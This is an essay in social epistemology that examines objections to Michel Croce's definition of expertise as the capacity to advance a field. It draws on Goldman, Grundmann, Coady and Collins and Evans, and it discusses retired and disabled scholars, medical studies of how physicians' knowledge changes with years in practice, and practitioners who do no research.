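# Objections to defining expertise as the capacity to advance a research field

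## What the research-based definition of expertise says

In the ordinary sense, an expert is a person who knows much more about a subject, or does something much better, than most people. Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another, have spent decades trying to say what makes someone an expert. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (2019), Michel Croce argues that an expert in a domain is someone with the capacity to contribute to its epistemic progress, which roughly means improving what the field knows, understands or can solve. Croce calls this view the research-oriented account, referred to here as the research-based definition.

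Critics object that some people seem to be experts even though they cannot advance their field, such as scholars disabled by illness and specialists in subjects where little remains to be discovered. They also argue that some people seem able to advance a field without being experts in it. How serious these objections are depends on exactly what Croce's definition requires and why he prefers it to the alternatives.

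### Why philosophers want a definition

People want a definition of expertise because they need to decide which specialists to trust. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who hears two specialists contradict each other could have good reasons for trusting one over the other. Socrates raises the same difficulty in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether anyone can tell a man who pretends to be a doctor from a real one. Laypeople usually cannot check specialists' claims, so they look at credentials, past successes, possible biases and the opinions of other specialists. These are all signs of expertise, but it is hard to judge how good they are without some idea of what expertise is.

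A reputation for expertise does not make someone an expert. Goldman distinguishes the two, and Eder and Brössel argue in their survey *Experts* that if reputation were enough, it would be self-contradictory to call a person with that reputation a fake. People do say this of charlatans, with good reason. *Misplaced trust in expertise* distinguishes fake experts, who lack competence in the field, from "rogue" experts, who have the competence but keep making claims that the evidence does not support. Sorting people into these groups requires some view of what the competence is. Croce (2019), in *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints*, a reply to Christian Quast, adds that a community with an objective account of expertise has firmer criteria for deciding whom to trust and can create ways of signalling to laypeople who the experts are.

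Eder and Brössel report that no definition of expertise has won wide acceptance. They decline to offer their own because, they argue, different experts are good at different cognitive tasks.

Most of the debate concerns only cognitive experts, whose expertise lies in judging what is true in a domain, as a historian's or a chemist's does. Performative experts are people whose expertise lies in doing something well, and Goldman's examples are violinists, billiards players and textile designers. Jamie Carlin Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, traces the distinction back to Plato's *Statesman*. He also reports that psychologists have cast doubt on it, since some of them explain both knowledge and performance by long, specialised practice. Goldman concedes that the line is not sharp, because intellectual work involves know-how too. Croce sets performative expertise aside at the start of his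 paper, so a great violinist who has never advanced anyone's knowledge of music is no objection to his definition. Critics have to find their counterexamples among cognitive experts.

### Goldman's two definitions

The first of two elements in Goldman's 2001 account is what he calls "actual attainment": an expert has more true beliefs about the domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Goldman adds that an expert must also possess a substantial body of truths, though he admits that he cannot say exactly how substantial. Without this minimum, someone who avoided a few common mistakes about a subject that nearly everyone gets badly wrong would count as an expert. Some such minimum does seem necessary. *What Do Experts Know?* points out that not every undergraduate who has taken a chemistry course is a chemistry expert, although such a student presumably holds more true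 beliefs about chemistry than most people do.

The second element, a "propensity", is the ability to use this stock of information to reach true answers to new questions. An expert knows which parts of the stock to draw on and how to use them, or which outside source to consult. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", which covers people who thoroughly know the evidence and the state of opinion in a field but whose own answers to its main questions are largely wrong.

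In 2018 Goldman instead defined experts by their function, meaning what they can do for other people, and then asked what a person must have in order to do it. Croce calls the first part the functional definition and the second the possession condition, and he describes the account at length because his own argument borrows its method. Goldman's functional definition is that someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they have the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, with a variety of problems or tasks in the domain that those others could not manage alone, and can do so by passing on distinctive knowledge or skill. This is the novice-based definition. His possession condition requires more true beliefs, and fewer false ones, than most people have, which is close to the first element of the 2001 account.

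Croce keeps the method but changes the function. He derives the new function from Goldman's older paper, turning the propensity to answer new questions into a capacity to contribute to the progress of a domain. This is a larger change than it looks, because a question can be new to the person who hears it even if specialists have long known how to answer it. For example, a patient's odd combination of symptoms may be new to a doctor. On the 2001 account, a doctor who works out the answer has the propensity Goldman had in mind. Croce's formula concerns questions still in dispute within the field, and many people who can answer questions that are new to them cannot help resolve those disputes.

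### From true beliefs to understanding

Before comparing the two functions, Croce corrects the possession condition, which both definitions need. He first drops the requirement about false beliefs, following David Coady and Oliver Scholz, two earlier critics of Goldman. A person who never thinks about a subject has hardly any beliefs about it, and so hardly any false ones. Croce imagines a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical research. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment, while the oncologists testing it may have several, but anyone who wanted to learn about the treatment would still ask the oncologists. Avoiding error is therefore not enough to make someone an expert. An expert also doesn't need to have fewer false beliefs than laypeople, since a scientist with a bold new theory may believe more falsehoods about the subject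 than someone who has no opinions on it.

The remaining condition is having more true beliefs than most people. Croce's main case against it is Denny, a young ski instructor with an exceptional memory. His lazy brother, Brett, must pass a licensing examination in physiology. The examiners have given every candidate a list of 10,000 questions, from which a computer will pick 100. Denny memorises all 10,000 questions and answers. During the examination, Brett sends him screenshots of the questions, and Denny returns the answers ten minutes later. He gets five wrong on purpose, as Brett instructed, to avoid suspicion. Brett scores 95 per cent and is the only candidate that year to pass with distinction.

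Denny now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and enough to meet any reasonable minimum. He also meets Goldman's functional definition, because he has helped someone with problems that the person could not have solved alone. Yet he is plainly no expert in physiology. He lacks understanding, which Croce, following Christoph Jäger, describes as a grasp of the systematic connections among the parts of a body of information. Denny can only match each question to its answer. Croce rejects the alternative explanation that Denny's beliefs lack justification. Denny took the answers from a reliable source, the examiners' own list, and has no reason to doubt it, so many epistemologists would grant that he knows them.

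Croce therefore replaces the condition about true beliefs with the condition that an expert understands the domain better than most people do. He takes from Catherine Elgin the idea that understanding comes in degrees along three dimensions. Breadth is the ability to fit a true belief about the domain into a wider set of beliefs about it. Depth concerns how many propositions a person's network of beliefs contains and how many non-trivial inferences connect them. Significance is the ability to see why a belief matters in the domain, beyond seeing that it is true.

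A defender of the older condition can reply that Denny memorised the wrong things. If a domain includes truths about its methods as well as its results, perhaps a person with enough true beliefs of both sorts could produce new knowledge, at least in a subject that needs no experiments. Croce answers with a second version in which the subject is algebra and Denny also memorises the true propositions about algebraic methods and skills. It is hard to see how that would enable him to do research in algebra. Croce's answer seems right, since a person can know that mathematicians use a certain technique without being able to tell when to use it.

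In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann argues against the understanding condition, citing the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann concludes that Ramanujan was an expert without understanding. Eder and Brössel doubt that he lacked understanding, because his insights, as his Cambridge host G. H. Hardy reported them, seem to be a clear example of grasping how mathematical facts are connected. The dispute does not affect Croce's functional definition, because nobody doubts that Ramanujan could advance mathematics.

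### Why helping novices is the wrong function

With the possession condition improved, Croce criticizes the novice-based definition. He argues from each of its two parts in turn that they do not fit together.

Someone can understand a subject superbly and still be bad at helping novices with it. They may not notice what a beginner finds obscure, may pitch every explanation too high or too low, or may be poor at asking questions that lead a learner to work something out. Helping novices takes further abilities that mastering a subject does not by itself provide. Among these, Croce lists sensitivity to the novice's needs, intellectual generosity and intellectual empathy.

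A person can help a novice while understanding very little. Croce describes a grandmother, Loren, who uses her vague and basic knowledge of zoology to teach her grandson how fish breathe, and a friend, Yaos, who has just begun a course in Portuguese and passes on what she has learned to someone who knows none. Both succeed because they know more than the person they are teaching. Croce is willing to call them epistemic authorities for that person, meaning people whose greater knowledge or understanding can help another reach some intellectual goal. But neither knows more about her subject than most people do, and it would be odd to call either an expert.

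Goldman has two possible answers. The first is to insist on his floor, which neither Loren nor Yaos would reach. Croce denies that the novice-based definition can justify a floor. He gives the example of Emma, a young member of a closed community under the sway of a faith healer. Emma has read one introductory textbook of medicine. She knows little by any absolute standard, but she can correct the false medical beliefs of everyone around her. If the function of experts is to help laypeople, Emma can fulfil it in her community, and a rule that excluded her would need some other justification. Goldman's second answer, which Croce does not discuss, is that his definition requires an expert to be able to help with "a variety of problems" in the domain. A grandmother with a rough idea of how gills work may not qualify. This weakens the example of Loren but does not remove the difficulty, because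 a teacher one chapter ahead of the class can help with many problems and still not be an expert.

The most telling case is Shyler, a chemist who makes and publishes discoveries but has no social skills and cannot teach. She works alone as far as she can and deals with other people only as much as she must to keep her job. Croce takes it as obvious that Shyler is an expert in chemistry. If she is, then not every expert can help laypeople learn.

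A supporter of the novice-based definition might reply that Shyler does help laypeople in the end, since other people can use her discoveries to answer their questions, just as they used the work of Marie Curie or of the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini. Croce thinks this reply saves the definition only by making "help" too broad. If the word covers both Shyler's discoveries and a grandmother's chat about fish, it no longer picks out any particular capacity that the two people share. He made a similar point against Quast, who held that experts must be able and willing to explain their work to the people they serve. Croce's counterexample is a physicist, nicknamed Ivory Tower, who serves the public well by developing cameras that let rescue teams see through walls, but refuses to discuss them with anyone.

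### The definition in full

Croce holds that a subject S is an expert in a domain D if and only if S has "the capacity to contribute to the epistemic progress of D". He adds that S can do so "by offering true answers to the questions under dispute in D". This condition replaces the capacity to help novices.

This definition counts Curie, Levi-Montalcini and Shyler as experts and excludes Loren, Yaos and Denny, as Croce wants. Loren and Yaos could not answer a question that was still open in ichthyology or in the study of Portuguese, and Denny has no idea what physiologists are currently trying to find out. But Croce is vague about how much a person must be able to contribute, and Eder and Brössel challenge him on this. On a generous reading, anyone who knows something that others do not could contribute enough to count as an expert. A stricter reading would need a standard, which he does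 not give.

The possession condition also requires more than understanding. A talented person may understand a field very well yet be unable to advance it, and an injury can destroy a scholar's ability to do research while leaving her memory of the subject intact. Croce therefore adds a set of intellectual virtues that he calls research-oriented abilities: thoroughness, perseverance, courage, self-scrutiny, creativity, open-mindedness, curiosity and autonomy. He explains most of them by their role in research. Curiosity leads a researcher to ask good questions, creativity helps her think of possible answers, and thoroughness lets her spot openings for progress in small details. Perseverance keeps a project going despite obstacles. She needs courage when defending a view may bring harm, and open-mindedness when a rival view deserves a hearing.

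Coady would call this addition redundant because nobody comes to understand a domain well without such virtues. Croce replies that some people reach that understanding on talent alone. The point matters because his list differs almost entirely from the list of abilities that make a good teacher, and he uses that difference to explain why someone can be great at research but poor at teaching, or the reverse. He concludes that society gains more when experts who cannot teach spend their time on research.

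In his functional definition, Croce claims that someone is an expert if and only if they have the capacity to advance their field. His possession condition is weaker. He says that better understanding together with the research virtues is "at least necessary" for this capacity, and he doubts that anyone could draw up a complete list. An objector who shows that some researcher has the capacity without courage, or without understanding in Croce's sense, has found a fault in his account of what the capacity requires, but not in his claim that the capacity makes someone an expert.

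### What a counterexample has to show

A definition that uses "if and only if" combines two claims, each open to different counterexamples. One is that the capacity to contribute to a domain's progress is necessary for expertise in that domain. To refute this, a critic needs one person who is clearly a cognitive expert in a domain and clearly lacks that capacity. The person must be an expert and lack the capacity in the same domain at the same time, since, as Eder and Brössel note, people can gain and lose expertise and can have it in one domain but not another. Never having contributed doesn't show that someone lacks the capacity. Someone who could settle an open question but has never tried still has it, and so does someone whom circumstances merely prevent from using it.

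The other claim is that the capacity is sufficient, so everyone who has it is an expert. A counterexample would be a person who clearly has the capacity to advance a domain but clearly is not an expert in it. One lucky discovery may not be enough to show this capacity, because a person can make a discovery by chance, much as a beginner can hit a bullseye without being able to play darts. The progress must also be in the domain in question, not a neighbouring one.

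Grundmann thinks the capacity to advance a field is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. His examples against necessity include an expert on the origin and quality of wine, whose domain is not a science. Against sufficiency, he cites mathematicians who have brought about enormous progress in biology without being biologists. Both examples can be disputed. Croce's definition refers to progress in a domain, not in a science, and knowledge about wine can presumably improve. The mathematicians' contribution might show expertise in a largely mathematical part of biology. Even if both examples succeed, they are compatible with the weaker claim that experts typically contribute to progress in their fields, which Grundmann accepts as a platitude. Croce soon broadened his account of experts, in his reply to Quast, to include practitioners as well as innovators.

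The definition also depends on what it means to have the capacity. Expertise could be a present disposition to contribute, whether or not the person has ever exercised it (the ability reading), or it could consist in having already contributed (the record reading). Croce's wording favours the ability reading, since he defines experts by what they have the capacity to do and, in the reply to Quast, gives "conceptual primacy" to dispositions. His favourite examples are less decisive, because Curie, Levi-Montalcini and Shyler all had both the ability to make discoveries and discoveries to their names. Croce even says at first that Shyler's discoveries are enough, intuitively, to make her an expert in chemistry. But when he explains why his definition counts her as one, he appeals to her capacity to further the progress of chemistry, which rests on her understanding and her research-oriented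 abilities.

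## Retired and disabled scholars

Researchers retire, fall ill and have accidents, and some of them stop adding to their fields without forgetting anything they knew. These people are the basis of an objection to the research-based definition:

1. Some scholars can no longer contribute to the progress of their field.
2. Some of these scholars still know the field, and judge questions in it, as well as they did when they were experts.
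3. Anyone who knows and judges as well as an expert is an expert.
4. Therefore some experts lack the capacity to contribute, and this capacity is not necessary for expertise.

Two phrases in the argument are ambiguous. A retired chemist without a laboratory "can no longer contribute" in one sense, although she has lost none of her skill. Judging questions in a field, the second phrase, may or may not include judging open questions. If it does, a scholar who judges as well as before can still work out answers to open questions, so it is doubtful that she lacks the capacity to advance the field. If it covers only settled questions, Croce can deny that judging them well is enough to make someone an expert.

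Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the scholar stopped doing research. Some retired scholars keep up with their subject and others fall behind. An injury may leave a scholar unable to learn anything new, or able to think as clearly as ever but unable to communicate her thoughts.

### Having an ability without using it

Philosophers who study dispositions distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A person has a general ability if she can do something across a suitable range of circumstances, and a specific ability if she can do it here and now, with the opportunity and equipment she has. A pianist on a flight with no piano on board has the general ability to play but not the specific one.

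An ability is masked when a person still has it but something prevents them from exercising it, as when a pianist is in handcuffs. The standard illustration of masking is a glass packed in foam, which is still fragile even though it will survive a fall. An ability is lost when whatever it depended on is gone, as when a pianist has forgotten how to play.

Croce's "capacity" has to be a general ability, meaning an ability to advance the field in suitable circumstances. If it were a specific ability, which depends on the person's present circumstances, Marie Curie would have stopped being an expert whenever she left her laboratory for a holiday. But this leaves open which circumstances are suitable, and most of the disagreement about disabled scholars is about how far those circumstances may differ from their actual ones.

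### Scholars who stop by choice

If a retired historian still reads the journals and could write another article if she wanted to, she can still advance her field, so she is not a counterexample to the definition. A retired chemist without a laboratory lacks the specific ability to run experiments, but she still has the general ability, because she could run them again once she had access to one.

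Croce includes curiosity among the virtues that the capacity to advance a field requires, but a scholar may retire because she is no longer curious about her subject. If curiosity means an actual desire to find things out, she lacks the capacity on Croce's account, even though she could still settle an open question if a former student asked for help. It would be odd to deny her expertise because she has lost interest, but the problem is with Croce's list of virtues and not with the functional definition, which she still meets.

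A scholar who retires and stops reading is harder to classify, because for a time she may look like an expert who cannot contribute. Her knowledge and her capacity to contribute both decay, though not necessarily at the same speed. After ten years she may still remember nearly everything she knew, and most of it may still be true. But she no longer knows which questions are open, and she could spend months proving something that others proved while she was away.

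Defenders of the definition can reply that a retired scholar could still contribute if she had time to catch up. Nearly all researchers have to read before they start on a new problem, and a professor who has spent three years as a dean would usually still be considered an expert, even before catching up on the literature. A general ability to do research must therefore allow for some catching up, but not an unlimited amount, or gifted first-year students would already be experts.

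Grundmann's extreme case is Ptolemy, who was an expert astronomer in his own time but would not be one if transplanted to the present, since he would not even know that the earth goes round the sun. Grundmann thinks he would eventually become an expert, so Ptolemy would have the ability to acquire expertise without yet having it. A scholar who has been away for a year resembles the dean, and one who has been away for forty may resemble Ptolemy. No sharp line separates them, but "expert" is a vague word anyway, and it seems natural to stop applying it at about the point where catching up would amount to retraining. Similarly, *The Trouble with Expertise*, a piece in The Philosophers' Magazine from outside this debate, describes an expert as someone "competent according to the current state of practice in their field", a standard that a scholar who has fallen far behind no longer meets.

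### How fast specialist knowledge goes out of date

How quickly an absent scholar falls behind depends on the field. Medicine is a useful example because researchers can compare what doctors believe with what clinical trials have established. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) searched for studies published between 1966 and mid-2004 that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. They treated age and years in practice as interchangeable because the two are closely correlated, and excluded studies of fewer than 20 doctors.

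The review covered 59 articles containing 62 evaluations. In 32 evaluations (52 per cent), doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 (21 per cent) they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen evaluations showed no association. Two showed performance rising with experience and later falling, and only two showed older or more experienced doctors doing better on at least one outcome and worse on none.

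The results for knowledge were the most uniform. All 12 studies that tested it found that doctors who were older or had practised longer knew less. In one of the better-designed studies, Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family practitioners about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin and beta-blockers, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as preventive lidocaine. Some of the older doctors had kept beliefs that turned out to be false. A scholar who leaves her field may do the same, and so end up knowing less about it than she seemed to know when she left, even if she forgets nothing.

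Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" during training and do not update them regularly. They also consider a cohort effect. Older doctors in these studies had trained before evidence-based medicine became common, so the gap might narrow as doctors who learned its methods early grow older. The best study would follow the same doctors over time, but the reviewers consider this impractical. They add that researchers who found no link with age may have been less likely to publish the result.

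Later evidence is much less one-sided. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviews 63 evaluations from 52 studies published between June 2004 and November 2020. Only 22 per cent of the evaluations found that more experience went with worse care on at least some measures, compared with 73 per cent in the earlier review. Another 43 per cent found that experience went with better care on at least some measures, and 35 per cent found no association. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. The change may reflect the cohort effect that Choudhry and colleagues suspected, but the two reviews also differ in what they measured. The newer one concerns quality of care, which depends on manual skill and good judgement as well as current knowledge.

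Studies that test doctors' knowledge directly have continued to find higher scores among recent graduates. *Inefficacy of different strategies to improve guideline awareness* reports a 2005 survey of 2,474 doctors' knowledge of guidelines for treating high blood pressure. Almost half of those in private practice for less than two years had adequate knowledge, compared with fewer than a third of those with more than 15 years. Even the newer doctors did badly, so years in practice cannot fully explain the poor results. *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians* also found higher scores among doctors who were under 35 or had less than ten years' service.

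There is some evidence that continued practice helps. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (2017) examines patients aged 65 and over. According to a summary in *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?*, patients of older doctors had higher mortality than patients of younger doctors in the same hospital, except when the doctor treated large numbers of patients. The hospitals assigned patients to doctors by work shift, so it is less likely that older doctors had higher mortality because their patients were sicker. Frequent practice may keep a doctor's knowledge fresh, or perhaps only doctors whose abilities have lasted go on seeing so many patients.

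*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists five changes that could produce these results and tend to happen together. As doctors age, their memory or reasoning may decline, they may forget what they learned in training, and medical standards may change. They also see more patients, and they may specialise and lose broader skills. Researchers can rarely separate these effects. The cause matters to the objection because a scholar who has only missed changes in standards can catch up by reading, while one whose reasoning has declined may never be able to contribute again. The doctors were all still practising, so the studies don't show how fast someone falls behind after stopping work. The figures still give some reason to doubt that any particular long-retired scholar knows the field as well as she used to.

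### Scholars who cannot communicate

Grundmann's own counterexamples avoid that doubt. He imagines an expert whom a stroke has just left unable to speak or write, but who still thinks clearly about his domain. He also imagines an expert logician who writes his proofs in a private notation that no one else can understand. Grundmann argues that such people lack capacities essential for scientific collaboration and so cannot promote scientific progress, yet remain experts. Neither man's knowledge or judgement has declined, so the remaining question is whether he has lost the capacity to contribute or still has it in masked form.

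The logician's case is the weaker of the two. Unless something prevents him from learning the standard notation, he could rewrite his proofs in it, so he has the general ability to contribute. If an impairment prevents him, his case is much like the stroke patient's. And if nobody could ever translate his notation, even with his help, nobody else could tell whether his marks were proofs at all, which makes it harder to be sure that he is an expert.

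The stroke patient can still work out answers to open questions but cannot communicate them. This looks like a masked ability, similar to the fragility of a glass packed in foam. A critic can reply that the foam is outside the glass, whereas the stroke has destroyed something in the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal in this way. The critic might add that contributing to a field always required both the ability to find answers and the ability to convey them, so a person who loses either can no longer contribute. Croce's wording supports the critic, because he describes experts as contributing "by offering true answers", and offering an answer requires communicating it.

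Croce could avoid the problem by returning to Goldman's propensity, which the stroke patient still has. An expert would then only need to be able to reach answers to open questions, whether or not he could pass them on. But a field does not advance when one person solves a problem without sharing the solution.

Eder and Brössel suggest a reply that keeps the public notion of contribution. They find Grundmann's intuition about the stroke patient hard to evaluate, and they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking, despite severe disability, contributed to science and educated laypeople with the help of technology. They suggest that people might not call someone an expert who could not advance science even with the most elaborate assistance conceivable, such as a mind reader. The stroke patient passes this test, because a mind reader would allow him to publish again.

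Hawking's case supports part of this reply, since it would be strange if a physicist's expertise depended on whether an engineer had yet invented a suitable device for him to speak with. Joseph Fins, in *Mosaic Decisionmaking and Reemergent Agency after Severe Brain Injury*, discusses people who, through neuroprosthetics, drugs and rehabilitation, have partly regained the ability to communicate. If one of them were a mathematician, it would be more natural to say that treatment had let her show her expertise again than that it had made her an expert for a second time.

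But allowing "any conceivable assistance" makes the test far too broad. Imagine an implant that gives its wearer a complete grasp of zoology and a supply of good research ideas. With it, Loren, the grandmother who has only a vague notion of how fish breathe, could advance zoology. Eder and Brössel do not have to call her an expert, because they offer their test only as a necessary condition. Croce would have to, since he treats the capacity to contribute as both necessary and sufficient for expertise. If any conceivable help counts, his account makes nearly everyone an expert in everything. Even as a necessary condition, the test excludes almost nobody.

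The obvious repair is to limit the help to devices that convey a person's thoughts without improving them. A mind-reading machine would let the stroke patient produce new results, but it would convey only vague ideas about gills from Loren. The implant would help any wearer equally, which shows that the expertise comes from the implant. Grundmann describes a similar case in which a friend takes the place of the implant. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he can immediately get the answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max is not an expert, even if his answers are highly reliable.

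With this limit, the research-based definition gives the right results for the stroke patient, the logician, Loren and Max. The limit is harder to apply to real patients, because drugs and rehabilitation may improve a person's thinking as well as her ability to express it. Fins argues that people recovering from such injuries are often somewhere between competent and incompetent to make decisions. Their expertise is probably intermediate too.

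### The scholar who cannot learn anything new

Croce himself describes the hardest case for his view. An outstanding scholar who has published dozens of important articles is in a car accident. It impairs her ability to do research and take in new information, but leaves her memory intact.

Croce cites David Coady's 2012 book *What to Believe Now* for this case. Coady holds that the practical role of an expert is to be someone laypeople can go to for accurate answers, and that anyone significantly better informed than most of their community is an expert. The injured scholar can still play that role, so she is still an expert by Coady's standard. Croce, however, argues that she has kept her understanding but lost the capacity to advance her discipline, because she can no longer keep up with it. He does not discuss whether she is still an expert, but his definition implies that she is not.

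Croce's explanation conflates two injuries with different effects. A scholar who can no longer learn loses the capacity to advance her field only gradually. Just after the accident, she is as up to date as her colleagues, and if she could still reason as before, she might solve an open problem using what she already knew. Later, an assistant could show her recent findings when she needed them, provided she could hold them in mind long enough to use them. The assistant would be giving her what every researcher gets from journals, and she would still do the thinking. A scholar with only this injury would therefore keep a general ability to contribute for some time.

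The objection is much stronger if the accident has also destroyed her ability to do research. Suppose she can explain everything her field has established, see how its parts fit together and apply it to cases that laypeople bring to her, but cannot make progress on any open question. A mind reader would not help, because she has no new results to convey, so her ability is lost rather than masked. Yet she answers every settled question exactly as she did before the accident, when nobody doubted that she was an expert.

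A defender of Croce might question whether the scholar could keep her understanding while losing the capacity to advance her field. Understanding in Croce's sense involves grasping how beliefs in a field follow from one another. If the scholar can still draw such inferences, perhaps she can answer some open question, and if she cannot, perhaps the accident has damaged her understanding after all. But research also usually requires building on intermediate results for months, and someone who cannot retain new information may be unable to do this however well she understands what she learned before.

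Croce could instead accept that the scholar has lost her expertise and say that people would still consult her because she remains, in his sense, an epistemic authority for nearly everyone. This explains her usefulness but puts her in the same category as Loren. Croce would need another way to distinguish her mastery of a science from Loren's partial memory of a few facts about fish.

Coady's verdict becomes less convincing as time passes after the scholar's accident. He sets no minimum standard beyond being better informed than others, so she might count as an expert for the rest of her life because most people never learn much about her subject. But if she were a cardiologist whose accident happened before the trials of lidocaine, she would go on recommending it long after her colleagues had stopped. The critic of Croce, however, needs her to remain an expert for only a week. If she does,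 it is because she understands what her field has established and can apply it, and the same is true of many healthy people who have never done any research.

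## Practitioners, teachers and researchers who do not publish

Most people who make their living from specialist knowledge never try to add to it. A family doctor prescribes drugs that other people discovered and tested, and a structural engineer calculates loads with long-established equations. Croce does not say how much an expert must be able to contribute. Eder and Brössel suggest that a demanding standard might exclude most doctors, engineers and architects, who use science but typically do not add to it.

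The word "typically" lets Croce allow for exceptions. Some doctors who have never done research could run a good clinical trial if a hospital gave them the time, and they are already experts if the definition requires only the ability to do research. The critic therefore needs examples of practitioners who lack that ability. They are probably common, since a doctor can treat patients well for forty years without the originality to frame a research question. Croce also counts creativity and curiosity among the virtues that research requires, which makes such examples easier to find.

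Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, gives a similar example of someone who understands a subject well enough to teach college courses in it but lacks the will or creativity to contribute to it. She concludes that the ability to contribute is sufficient for expertise but probably not necessary. However, a teacher who could do research but would rather not still counts as an expert under Croce's definition, like the retired historian who could still write another article. Only the teacher who lacks creativity is a counterexample, because the definition excludes her no matter how well she understands her subject.

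Croce seems content with this result. At the end of his paper, he pairs researchers with experts and teachers with epistemic authorities. He adds that students do best with a researcher who can also teach, because she is less likely to pass on outdated information and can direct them to issues worth exploring. That is a reason to prefer her as a teacher, but it doesn't show that a colleague who only teaches is not an expert. A colleague who has mastered only an introductory course may be no more of an expert than a good graduate. But if she follows the journals and can tell which new results are sound, she seems to lack only ideas of her own.

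Grundmann's expert on the origin and quality of wine raises the same problem outside universities. She can taste a wine and say where it comes from and how good it is, and that seems to be enough to make her an expert. Even if knowledge about wine can improve, she doesn't have to be able to improve it.

### Experts who judge particular cases

Croce's definition covers only cognitive experts, so a defender could say that practitioners are performative experts, since designing buildings and making people well are things that architects and doctors do. A surgeon's skill with a scalpel probably is performative, like a violinist's skill with a bow, and critics should not use it against Croce.

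But a pathologist who spends her days deciding whether tissue samples contain cancer treats nobody. She produces only judgements about what is true, and Grundmann describes cognitive experts as people who competently produce judgements. Fileva, who requires experts to be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on other experts, also uses pathologists as an example. If a pathologist applies the accepted criteria to difficult samples more accurately than almost any of her colleagues but could never devise better criteria, she is a cognitive expert who cannot advance pathology.

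The defender might answer that recognising a tumour is a trained perceptual skill and therefore performative. But designing an experiment and constructing a proof are also skills. If relying on a skill made an expert performative, Croce's definition would apply to few researchers. The wine expert's verdict can also be true or false, as can a lawyer's opinion that a contract is invalid.

### When practice adds to knowledge

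Perhaps practice is itself a contribution. Before the pathologist looked at the sample, nobody knew whether this patient had cancer, and afterwards somebody did.

Croce, however, requires answers to "questions under dispute" in the domain. If every new truth counted as progress, the definition would exclude almost no one. Croce's grandmother, Loren, would advance zoology whenever she noticed that one of her grandson's goldfish had died. Doctors use pathology to determine whether a particular patient has cancer, but pathology as a field is not trying to settle that question.

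Some practice adds to a field's knowledge. A doctor who reports an unexpected side effect, or an engineer who works out why a bridge collapsed, gives colleagues information they can use in other cases. The reply may be stronger if it claims only that good practitioners can recognise when a case does not fit the accepted categories. A pathologist who sees that a tumour matches no known type has found something researchers in her field need to know, even if she leaves them to explain it. Loren could not do the same in zoology, because she does not know the categories.

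This version excludes the right people, but it alters Croce's definition. Croce expects experts to give true answers, and spotting an anomaly only raises a question. This version also gives an odd explanation of why the pathologist is an expert. Hospitals value her for thousands of correct diagnoses, and her ability to spot anomalies is a by-product of the knowledge that lets her make them.

### Croce's practitioners and innovators

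Croce took a different approach in his reply to Quast, published the same year as his definition, and divided expertise into two broad kinds. Domain-oriented experts can reliably provide some service in a domain, and his examples include plumbers, scuba divers, wine tasters, lawyers, doctors, musicians and scholars. Novice-oriented experts can explain the domain to other people, as teachers and popularisers of science do.

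Domain-oriented experts may be practitioners or innovators. Practitioners meet the specific needs of people in their community by mending leaky pipes, restoring people's health or performing jazz. Innovators improve the community's capacity to meet such needs by designing stronger pipes, developing cancer therapies or composing jazz. Croce says that some people in each role do not fill the other, and that either role is enough for domain-oriented expertise.

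Everyone mentioned in the objection now counts as an expert of some sort. The pathologist, the engineer and the wine taster are practitioners, and Fileva's college teacher is a novice-oriented expert. But Croce has given up the claim that all experts can advance their fields. He could try to reconcile the two papers by pointing out that the first covers only cognitive experts, while the second covers experts in general. This fails because the pathologist is both a practitioner and a cognitive expert, and the two papers classify her differently.

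The broader account needs a new way to exclude amateurs. Quast described his father-in-law, a hobby craftsman who mends a leaky drainpipe for him and his wife, as a "private expert" relative to the couple. Croce argues, however, that someone who has learned over the years to mend one particular pipe at home is not an expert, because he would be unreliable in similar situations where a proficient plumber would succeed. Croce's other example is his aunt Renata, who helps people in a Ligurian village to like and comment on Facebook posts but knows little else about social networks. He therefore requires reliability across a reasonably wide range of cases. The pathologist meets this standard, which does not involve research.

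Croce complained that Goldman's word "help" became too broad to pick out a shared capacity. The same complaint now applies to the "service" that a plumber and a theoretical physicist both provide. Croce's best answer is probably that experts in different domains need not share a single capacity. He notes that a carpenter's competence may consist mostly of experience and practical skill, and a historian's mostly of analytical skill and theoretical understanding. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce take a similar view of moral expertise, which they refuse to reduce to any one model. This view is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the research-based definition of expertise.

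### Contributory and interactional expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also speak of experts who contribute, but in a different sense from Croce. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) describe contributory expertise as the ability to contribute to "an area of practical accomplishment". A person contributes in this sense by competently doing a field's work, whether or not this advances the field. A plumber who fits pipes to the usual standard has contributory expertise, and so does the pathologist.

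Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialist field, which a person can have without being able to do the field's practical work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that people acquire it by talking with specialists over a long period. A fluent speaker can follow technical arguments and make technical judgements, as well as use the jargon. Contributory experts, who can do the practical work, are fluent too. Collins and Evans call people who have only the fluency "special interactional experts", and their examples include high-level journalists and coaches who have never played the sport they coach. They also conjecture that, in any test conducted purely in language, such a person could in principle do as well as a practitioner.

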